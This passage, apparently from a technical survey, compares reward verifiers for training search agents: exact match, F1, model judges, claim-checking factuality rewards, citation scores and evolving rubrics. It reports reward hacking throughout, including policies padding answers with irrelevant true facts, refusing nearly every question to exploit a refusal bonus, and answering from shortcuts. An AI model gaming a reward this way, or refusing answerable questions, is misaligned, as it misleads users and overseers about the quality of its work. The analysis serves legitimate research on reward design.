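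### Replacing F1 with a judge

Wan and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of the two rewards in a search agent, using a 7-billion-parameter policy and the live web. They trained one version with F1 as the reward and another with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, keeping everything else the same, and repeated the training three times for each version. For the test, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded answers to questions from ten benchmarks.

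The judge-trained agents did much better. Wan and colleagues show the gain as a learning curve but don't give a figure for it. Their better-known result, a rise from 61.4% to 71.1% correct, also includes the effect of later changes. They replaced GRPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simpler algorithm that learns only from rollouts by the current policy. They added harder training questions, removed faulty ones and selected the rest by difficulty. They also let the agent continue after a malformed tool call during the test, which accounts for the last 1.2 points. The judge's share is at most about 8.5 points if none of the other changes lowered the score.

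The test also favours the judge-trained agent somewhat, because a similar judge graded both training and test. An agent trained on F1 has learned to match the wording of the references, which earns no credit on the test. Developers often accept this mismatch. *SearchGym* (2026), for example, trains search agents on a simulated web with F1 as the reward and uses a judge to grade the test.

Two checks count against the possibility that the agent had learned to produce answers that Gemini models in particular would accept. Training with GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge made no clear difference to the results, and the researchers largely agreed with the 100 test verdicts they inspected by hand.

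The cheap judge and the stronger one agreed on 97.6% of the 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements and found that the cheap judge was wrong in 15 cases, where it rejected 11 correct answers and accepted 4 wrong ones. The stronger judge was wrong in the other 13, where it rejected correct answers. The cheap judge's error rate was at least 1.3%. It could be higher, because this comparison misses wrong answers that both models accepted.

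Even an accurate judge can give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. One question in the test benchmarks asked where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed and listed only Koh Phi Phi, although the film crew also worked in Phuket, Bangkok and elsewhere. A judge that follows this reference will reject "Phuket". Wan and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to look for faulty questions and references in their training data, and it rejected 62% of the original questions and 39% of the harder ones they had added. Those shares rest on a model's classifications and include questions that were ambiguous or badly formed. But if they are even roughly right, faulty references may have caused more wrong rewards than the judge's own errors did.

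### Exact match against F1

Developers who don't want to pay for a judge have to choose between exact match and F1. Search-R1 uses exact match, while DeepResearcher, EvolveSearch and R1-Searcher use F1, according to *Deep Research: A Survey of Autonomous Research Agents* (Wenlin Zhang et al., 2025). Two studies compared the two rewards directly, without including a judge, and reached opposite conclusions, so it is unclear whether F1's partial credit makes it the better choice.

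In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Search-R1 and trained it using PPO with three rewards. The third was F1, minus 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. The table gives average scores over seven question-answering datasets.

| Training reward | 7B agent, exact match | 7B agent, F1 | 3B agent, exact match | 3B agent, F1 |
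|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Agents trained on plain F1 did worse than agents trained on exact match, even when evaluated on F1, because the policy stopped answering. When the score fell during training, the share of rollouts with an answer also fell, while accuracy among the remaining answers was fairly stable. Adding penalties kept the policy answering by making a wrong answer score higher than no answer.

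Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning zero. But this is also true of exact match, and F1 gives partial credit to many wrong answers, so the policy should have had more reason to answer under F1. The penalties clearly helped, but the explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two rewards. Nobody tried exact match with the same penalties, so it is also unclear whether F1 with penalties is better than exact match.

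Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the reverse with a much smaller policy (0.8 billion parameters). They trained it by GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. Their rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds, which control data order and rollout sampling.

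Within the first 180 training steps, the best exact-match score averaged 0.271 for agents trained on exact match, 0.305 for those trained on F1 and 0.307 for those trained on F1 with the floor. The untrained model scored 0.092. Exact match came last at all three seeds, which would happen by chance 1 time in 27 if the reward made no difference. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Jayadas and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report the scores. Over the full runs, exact match came last at only two of the three seeds, so agents trained on it may just improve more slowly at first.

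Their proposed explanation is that, with exact match, the model can learn nothing from most groups of rollouts. Early in training, about 4.5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every rollout had that chance of success, all five rollouts for a question would fail 79% of the time. The real share was probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on easy questions. F1 can still rank five failed answers by their word overlap with the reference. The researchers didn't record the spread of rewards within groups, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

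On the questions that need several facts, 22.8% of rollouts by the agents trained on exact match did not finish, compared with 12.7% for agents trained on F1 and 5.0% for agents trained on F1 with the floor. But among rollouts that finished after two searches, the agents trained on exact match were right slightly more often than the others.

In both studies the worse reward produced an agent that too often failed to answer, but the worse reward was F1 in one study and exact match in the other. The studies differ in model size, training algorithm, training questions and prompt, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Size alone probably doesn't, since Jayadas and colleagues note that R1-Searcher's developers found F1 better at 7 billion parameters. It is sensible to track the share of rollouts that end in an answer and to add a penalty or floor if it falls. This isn't always needed,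 since Wan and colleagues added a small reward for wrong answers in the right format to their judge's reward, and it made almost no difference.

A floor also makes the training reward harder to interpret. In one of the seeds Jayadas and colleagues ran, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward of the three versions but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because the floor rewarded well-formed wrong answers.

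### How often rules and judges are wrong

Most measurements of answer verifiers come from mathematics, where a rule-based checker extracts the final answer, normalises the notation and tests whether the result equals the known answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones.

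This literature reports precision and recall, which are easy to confuse with error rates. A verifier's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall, but the false-positive rate is not 1 minus precision, because precision also depends on the share of all answers that are correct.

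*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. The checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

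*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a rule with a judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the rates from this comparison as Gupta and Joshi report them. It also includes AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that El Mansouri and colleagues tested in *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026).

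| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

When the policy is weak, the judge's false positives are a bigger problem than their rate suggests. If a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, this judge accepts correct answers amounting to 21% of the total and wrong answers amounting to 25%, so more than half of the rewarded answers are wrong. The rule rewards only correct answers, but it misses some of them.

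AceMath-7B-RM is a clear exception to judges' tendency to be lenient, although the wrong answers it was tested on were artificial corruptions of correct ones. Huang and colleagues found another exception when they gave several judges only the answers that a rule had rejected, roughly a sixth of which were correct. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters reached a precision of 79% and a recall of 59%, so it accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 41% of correct ones. Wan and colleagues' two judges also erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, at least where they disagreed. The evidence that judges are lenient is therefore weaker than the evidence that rules are strict, and a developer should measure a particular judge before assuming it is lenient.

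Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. Xin's audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows a small relative error. Xin also found that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, although all of them were mathematically identical to the reference. For search agents, the most important example of a rule that rewards wrong answers is F1, which gives substantial credit to wrong dates and names.

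Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's tendency to be too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model. This fits the evidence better than the simple view that rules are strict and model judges are lenient.

Another method combines a rule with a judge, sending an answer to the judge only if the rule rejects it. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems, without tools. It averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the rule alone, and training took 25.7% longer. The method recovers many of the rule's false negatives and avoids running the judge on easy matches. But it does little about the judge's false positives, because the rule rejects nearly all wrong answers and so passes them to the judge.

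It is unclear how well the rates for mathematics apply to search agents. Deciding whether two formulas are equal may require a calculation, while deciding whether "Trojans" matches "the Trojan side" does not. A judge therefore probably makes fewer mistakes on short factual answers, and Wan and colleagues' results are consistent with that. But search questions can also be much harder to answer, so false positives can make up a larger share of the rewards. Wan and colleagues' best agent got about 6% of BrowseComp questions right. At that success rate, a judge that accepts every correct answer and just 1% of wrong ones would give about one in eight of its rewards to a wrong answer.

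Nearly all of these rates also come from fixed sets of answers. During training, the policy's answers change, and it may produce more of those that the verifier misjudges. For some judges, these include empty answers. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and that none studied the verification of agents during training.

### A correct match can reward poor research

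Suppose a question describes a singer by her perfume, her year of birth and a film she appeared in, and asks where she was born. One agent checks all three clues. Another searches only for the perfume, finds Britney Spears and answers "McComb, Mississippi". Both agents get full reward because their answers match the known answer. The shortcut does no harm here because the perfume identifies her. But if most training questions can be answered without checking every clue, the policy has no incentive to check them all, and it will fail on questions where several people fit the first clue.

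A lucky guess also earns full reward. Suppose the policy narrows the answer down to five candidates and picks one at random. It will be right 20% of the time, so the question could pass Wan and colleagues' difficulty filter. If only one rollout in a group of eight guesses correctly, it gets a large advantage because success was rare, and the update reinforces everything the policy did in that rollout, including the decision to stop searching.

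Such a reward is a false positive if the designer wants to reward only answers the agent has established, but not if any correct answer should be rewarded. Gupta and Joshi point out that, in reasoning generally, a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive. A more accurate judge wouldn't remove these false positives, because the final answer doesn't contain the information needed to detect them.

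Xu, Lu and colleagues' reward penalises answering without searching, but this helps only a little, because a correct answer from memory still earns 0.9 and a single irrelevant search avoids the penalty. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) goes further by adding credit for identifying the hidden entities in a question and citing evidence that links them to the answer, and reports that this discourages shortcuts.

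## Verifiers that check claims against retrieved evidence

A request for a biography of Britney Spears has no reference answer. A good reply might contain ten facts or thirty, in any order, and two good replies might share only half their facts. To score such a reply, a verifier has to find evidence itself and check the reply's claims against it.

In most controlled studies of these verifiers, the policy answers from memory and only the verifier searches. The results may not carry over to search agents, which can look up what they don't know.

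### From a long answer to one score

These verifiers borrow their procedure from evaluation methods such as FActScore and VeriScore, which measure how often long answers are wrong. A language model extracts the claims from the answer, each a single statement that a judge can check alone. A search engine or document index returns passages for each claim. A judge reads the claim with its passages and marks it supported or unsupported, and a formula combines the verdicts. (Citation checks can skip the search, because the answer itself names the page.)

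The simplest formula scores an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Papers on long answers call this share the answer's *precision*, which is different from the verifier's precision. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a slightly different formula, S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. If the evidence supports 8 claims out of 10, the score is 8/11, or 0.73. The table shows how one mistake changes this score.

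| Step | Mistake | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8/11 | 0.73 |
| Extraction | Leaves out one unsupported claim | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Extraction | Lists one supported claim three times | 10/13 | 0.77 |
| Search | Misses the evidence for two true claims | 6/11 | 0.55 |
| Search | Returns an unreliable page that repeats a false claim | 9/11 | 0.82 |
| Judging | Rejects one supported claim | 7/11 | 0.64 |
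| Judging | Accepts one unsupported claim | 9/11 | 0.82 |

The formula matters just as much. With the same correct verdicts, plain precision gives 0.80, while a rule that fails any answer containing an error gives 0.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods for making models more factual and examined VeriScore, which they used to grade the results. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of the answers. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it counted bare song titles as supported claims. In another biography, it counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two separate facts.

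The source of evidence made a bigger difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths as many claims as the web did. A verifier with a narrow set of documents will therefore reject many claims just because the documents don't mention them.

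Two of the researchers tested the judging step by labelling 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. So this judge mostly errs by being too strict, unlike many judges that compare final answers. These estimates are rough because the researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims they both labelled.

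### Supported, true and relevant

Suppose a biography of Britney Spears says that she was born in Jackson, and the search returns a fan page with the same mistake. The claim is supported but false. If the biography correctly says McComb but the search returns only reviews of her albums, the claim is true but unsupported, and the judge marks it the same way as an invented one. If the biography adds that Mississippi became a state in 1817, the claim is true and easy to support but irrelevant to her life.

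The procedure measures only whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim. Better search makes support a more reliable sign that the claim is true, but it does not make the claim more relevant, and general facts are often the easiest to get right.

### FactGRPO and padding with irrelevant facts

The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is called FactGRPO in the study by Amatya and colleagues. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets

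reward = S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The middle term rewards detail. *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. λ and μ are the weights on these two terms. The main version of the model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate reward for detail.

The researchers added the 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives longer answers a small advantage. For example, 24 supported claims out of 30 score 0.77, while 8 out of 10 score 0.73. A single supported claim scores only 0.5, which discourages the policy from stating one safe fact and stopping.

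The same term rewards padding. If 10 true but irrelevant claims are added to the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, the first term becomes 18/21, or 0.86, although the answer is no more useful and still contains its two unsupported claims. Removing those two claims instead would raise the term to 8/9, or 0.89, but the policy would have to identify which of its claims are wrong, which it doesn't need to do to add easy facts.

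The judged term can't fully prevent this, because it is worth at most 0.1 and the padding gained 0.13. If the short answer wins the judge's comparison, it scores 0.83, while the padded answer scores 0.86 despite losing. Seven irrelevant claims would be enough for the padded answer to score higher.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this behaviour in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then offered information on immigration law and listed many correct facts about it.

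### How well FactGRPO worked

Checking one answer with the original VeriScore took about two minutes, too long for training that scores thousands of rollouts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, mostly by extracting claims from all the sentences together, running the web searches in parallel, and judging all the claims as a batch. Their version still needed 32 H100 GPUs to run the 70-billion-parameter models that extracted and judged the claims, while the policy being trained had 8 billion parameters.

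The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, first on 3,000 example answers and then by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions, with four rollouts for each. They tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table shows the averages for different versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

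| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| First term and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| First term and judged term (main version) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

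The main version gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims. The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, and the researchers found that its answers contained more general statements with little bearing on the question. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to raise its measured factuality by padding. The judged term helped a lot even with a weight of 0.1, probably because most rollouts don't differ by ten irrelevant claims, so a bonus of 0.1 often determines which scores higher.

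Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, got nearly the same precision as FactGRPO (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. So FactGRPO's advantage was mainly that its answers were more helpful.

It is less clear how much of the main version's precision gain came from padding. The test used the original VeriScore with different models from those used in training, which guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one judge. But both versions of VeriScore credit irrelevant claims, so changing the models doesn't remove that weakness. The win rate suggests that padding was not severe. Nobody checked the answers by hand, because that would have cost an estimated $4 per answer.

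Another way to discourage padding is to decide in advance which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight answers to each question from the base model, check their claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important claims it supports as a checklist. One part of the reward is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Facts about immigration law would not raise that share for a question about Leon Wildes. They could still raise another part of the reward, which averages a small trained model's estimates of how likely each claim is to be true, though a length penalty works against this.

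This method also needs no searches during training, but the checklist contains only facts that the base model already produced from memory. A search agent would get no credit for facts it had to look up, even though looking up such facts is the main reason to have a search agent.

### Rejecting an answer for a single contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler reward that doesn't count claims, called a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. A judge checks the whole answer against retrieved passages and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradictions and 1 if it finds none.

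To save time, they collected the documents before training. For each training question, they used an answer from an earlier chatbot conversation as a search query to gather up to ten web pages. During training, a program selects the eight passages that best match the policy's answer, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, checks the answer against them in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as checking claim by claim.

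Padding an answer cannot raise this reward, because an answer without contradictions already gets the maximum score and each added claim risks a contradiction. The reward therefore favours short answers. If a policy gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently, and the judge catches every error, a 10-claim answer gets the reward 60% of the time and a 30-claim answer only 21% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their trained models nevertheless gave almost as many correct claims as before training. A penalty for drifting from the original model probably helped. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

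The reward also treats missing evidence in the opposite way from VeriScore. If the answer invents an award for a little-known singer and the passages don't mention awards, VeriScore marks the claim as unsupported, while the binary reward doesn't penalise it. This protects true claims that the search failed to confirm, but any invention on a subject the passages don't cover also goes unpenalised. Such gaps may be common, since the documents came from a search based on someone else's answer.

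Chen, Asai and colleagues report that training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%. The absolute figures are less certain, because the paper gives the untrained model's rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model they trained on VeriScore. But they don't mention a relevance term like FactGRPO's when describing that comparison model. Leaving out that term also made answers less helpful in FactGRPO's own experiments, so the full FactGRPO reward may not cause as large a drop.

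### What a policy earns for saying "I don't know"

A policy that lacks the answer can guess or abstain, and the reward determines which it learns. In *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which uses short questions with known answers, a judge gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The policy also gets +1 or −1 for its format, plus the share (0 to 1) of factual claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. This last term is meant to stop the policy from learning false reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

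The table compares the three rewards on a question that calls for a single fact. It leaves out FactGRPO's judged term and KnowRL's terms for format and reasoning.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO, first term | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary reward | 1 | 0 if the judge finds a contradiction, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| KnowRL | +2 | −1 | +1 |

FactGRPO's first term never scores a guess below a plain refusal. Under the binary reward, an answer can't score higher than a refusal, so the policy keeps answering only because the starting model tends to answer and training penalises drift from its behaviour. KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average, which is more than refusing earns only if *p* is above two thirds. If refusing earned 0, the threshold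 would be one third.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while the number of correct answers stayed at 5 out of 300. The policy had learned to refuse more often, which is useful to someone who would otherwise have believed a wrong answer.

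Amatya and colleagues found that this reward could train a policy to refuse nearly every question. In four of their training runs, the refusal rate reached 97% to 100%. A run that followed the KnowRL paper's settings, including initial training on examples, kept it at about 0.2%. They also tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the original model. However, it refused 93% of the questions and answered two correctly, while the original model answered nine correctly.

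Besides answering or refusing, a search agent can keep searching. If it currently finds the answer to half of a group of questions, KnowRL's reward would give it 0.5 on average for answering and 1 for refusing. Training could then teach it to give up on questions it might have learned to solve. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

FactGRPO has a different problem. It gives nothing for a plain refusal but may give almost full marks for a refusal followed by general facts. When Amatya and colleagues asked their version of the model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93. A similar answer about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple instead and got 0.84.

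### Five methods on the same test

The published results are hard to compare because each method used its own base model, training data, test questions and judge. Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) retrained FactGRPO, KnowRL, FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH, once in a setup close to each original paper and once on a common base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME, which trains on preference pairs, improved the accuracy of biographies as reported but, contrary to the original paper, lost helpfulness. FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points, while a version retrained without part of the original training data lost 2.6. FAITH, which adds an estimate of what the model knows to the prompt, improved on two of its four datasets, and by much less than reported. FactGRPO raised the precision of biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a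 reported rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims fell, although the original paper had reported an increase.

On the common benchmark, no method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. The table shows precision on about 490 biographies and on about 250 factual requests from Alpaca-Fact, before and after a language model filtered out irrelevant claims.

| Method | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered |
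|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH appears to do best on biographies only because it usually answered in a word or two. The one other significant gain was FactGRPO's on filtered biographies, measured by an F1 score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. This gain was small (0.017) and disappeared when the researchers changed how many claims count as a complete answer.

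Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the trained models that wrote long answers, which shows that VeriScore gives a good deal of credit to such claims. It doesn't show that training caused the padding, because the untrained model also lost about 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca-Fact. The true drops are probably smaller because the filter also removed many relevant claims. Two people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with only 55% of the removals.

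Amatya and colleagues also found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. They describe this as reward hacking, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The 36% is the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was about 46%. FactGRPO's training reward also rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, and it should have risen more if the policy was learning to exploit it. The study does show that answers with more irrelevant claims get higher rewards, so there is an incentive to add them. FactGRPO's own comparison of rewards is better evidence that a policy will learn to do so when it trains for long enough.

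The study can't establish what these rewards would do in a full training run, mainly because it trained the models so little. The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and updated only a small adapter (a set of extra weights added to the model) instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to a tenth of the training budget and not to the method as a whole. On the common benchmark, every method used such an adapter and was trained only once, so the results could also vary by chance. Most of the change in the models came from the preliminary training on example answers, and the later reinforcement learning, which uses the reward, added very little.

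The researchers wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the study appeared. They supplied some missing training data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost.

Separate results suggest that the choice of base model also matters. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with a VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, to compare these rewards with their own method. The table shows the models' average scores on five question sets, using a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

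| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

Both rewards clearly helped the Llama model, which has the same family and size as the one that showed almost no gain in the reproduction, so short training is a plausible reason for that failure. But neither reward did much for the two smaller Qwen models, on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in false claims. The different measures may explain part of this disagreement. Luo and colleagues also had less reason to tune these rewards than their own method, which scored higher on every model in the table.

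## Verifiers that check citations and chains of evidence

Many research agents cite their sources, so a verifier can check whether the cited source supports each claim instead of running its own search. A reader would make the same check by following the link.

A verifier that checks only citations leaves the choice of sources to the agent, which can earn reward even for a false claim by finding any page that supports it. Nakano and colleagues pointed out the same problem with WebGPT's references.

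### DR Tulu's reward for each citation

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to write long, cited answers to research questions. The agent's tools return passages with identifiers, and the agent marks each claim in its answer with the identifiers of the passages that support it. The citation reward lists the claims with their identifiers and then applies three checks:

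- A program computes the share of cited identifiers that exist, which catches references the agent made up.
- A judge rates how well the passages cited for a claim support it: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one and gives 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't.
- The judge also rates whether the cited passages are relevant to the claim, with 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets 1.

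Each claim's score is the F1 of its support *s* and relevance *r*, which is 2*sr*/(*s* + *r*), or 0 if both are 0. The reward is then

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of valid identifiers

The table applies this to five claims from a biography of Britney Spears.

| Claim | Citation | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in McComb | A passage that gives her birthplace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
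| She released her first single in 1998, aged 16 | A passage with the date but not her age | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| She has sold 150 million records | A passage on her career with no sales figures | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She grew up in Louisiana | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| This answer covers her early career | None, and it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.53 and all three identifiers exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4, or 0.72. More than half of the reward comes from citing identifiers that exist. An answer that cites a real but useless passage for every claim would still get 0.4.

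The relevance check adds little, because a passage that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, and when support is 0, the F1 is 0 regardless of relevance. So in practice a claim scores 1, 0.67 or 0.

Because the reward averages over claims, a policy can raise it by adding claims that are easy to cite. In the example, adding five sentences copied from retrieved passages, each with the right identifier, would raise the reward from 0.72 to 0.86. Shao and colleagues note that a policy can gain citation reward by copying text word for word, and they rely on another part of the reward to discourage this.

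### Criteria that change during training

That other part is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task. A judge checks each criterion separately. DR Tulu's judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the rubric score is a weighted average of these scores. Negative criteria describe faults and have negative weights.

Before training, a program runs a web search on each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write a first set of criteria, which stays in use throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 also compares the policy's rollouts for a question, along with their search results, and writes a few new criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. Shao and colleagues call these new criteria *evolving rubrics*. If one rollout finds an important study that the others missed, a new criterion can reward mentioning it. If several rollouts copy their sources, a new negative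 criterion can penalise copying.

The list would otherwise grow without limit, so after each step a program removes any new criterion on which all the rollouts got the same score. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so it doesn't affect GRPO's comparison. The program then ranks the remaining new criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the highest-ranked. This is sensible if the judge is accurate, but a vague criterion that the judge scores almost at random would also have a high standard deviation, so the ranking could favour it.

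In one small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model without tools on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its answers contained Python code, which nobody had anticipated. The evolving rubrics began to penalise the code, and it became rarer. In full training, leaving out the evolving rubrics lowered the average score by up to two points. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the agent's average score on four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

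The citation reward seems to have contributed little to this gain. The main run used it only for the first 650 steps. When Shao and colleagues split a run into one branch with the citation reward and one without, the two performed about equally well. But both branches began from the same partly trained policy, which may have already learned to cite if its earlier training included the citation reward.

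Evolving rubrics still begin with a question and a model's guess at what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the criteria before the question. A language model takes a broad topic, retrieves documents, and splits the topic into narrower questions, keeping only those answerable from the documents. After up to three rounds of splitting, it turns the narrowest questions into criteria and writes a research question that covers them. A second model checks each result, and 9,064 of about 10,000 candidates passed. The agent is therefore graded on what the question requires, and each factual criterion has a known source. The agent can find that source because it searches the same document collection during training.

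DeepRubric's reward weights the rubric at 0.5, citation quality at 0.2, format at 0.2 and search tool use at 0.1. The rubric checks what the report says, and the citation term checks whether its sources support it. Zhu and colleagues report results comparable to DR Tulu's with about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which they describe as roughly 13 times fewer than DR Tulu used. Shao and colleagues give 27,000 GPU-hours for DR Tulu's final run, which is 36 times as many, so the two papers may be counting different runs. The systems also differ in their judges, search tools and hardware, so better rubrics may explain only part of the reduction.

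### Rewarding a complete chain of evidence

An agent can cite a perfect source for its answer and still ignore most of the question. For example, it might identify a singer using only the clue about a perfume. *Chaining the Evidence* proposes *citation-aware rubric rewards* (CaRR), which give the agent extra reward for also establishing the other clues.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements, with placeholders for the *hidden entities*, which are the people, places and things that the question leaves unnamed. Suppose the question asks for the birthplace of a singer who was born in 1981, released a perfume called Curious, and starred in a 2002 film. The hidden entities are the singer, the film and the birthplace. The table shows the five statements and how two rollouts with the correct answer might do on them.

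| Statement | First rollout | Best rollout in the group |
|---|---|---|
| The singer released a perfume called Curious | Met | Met |
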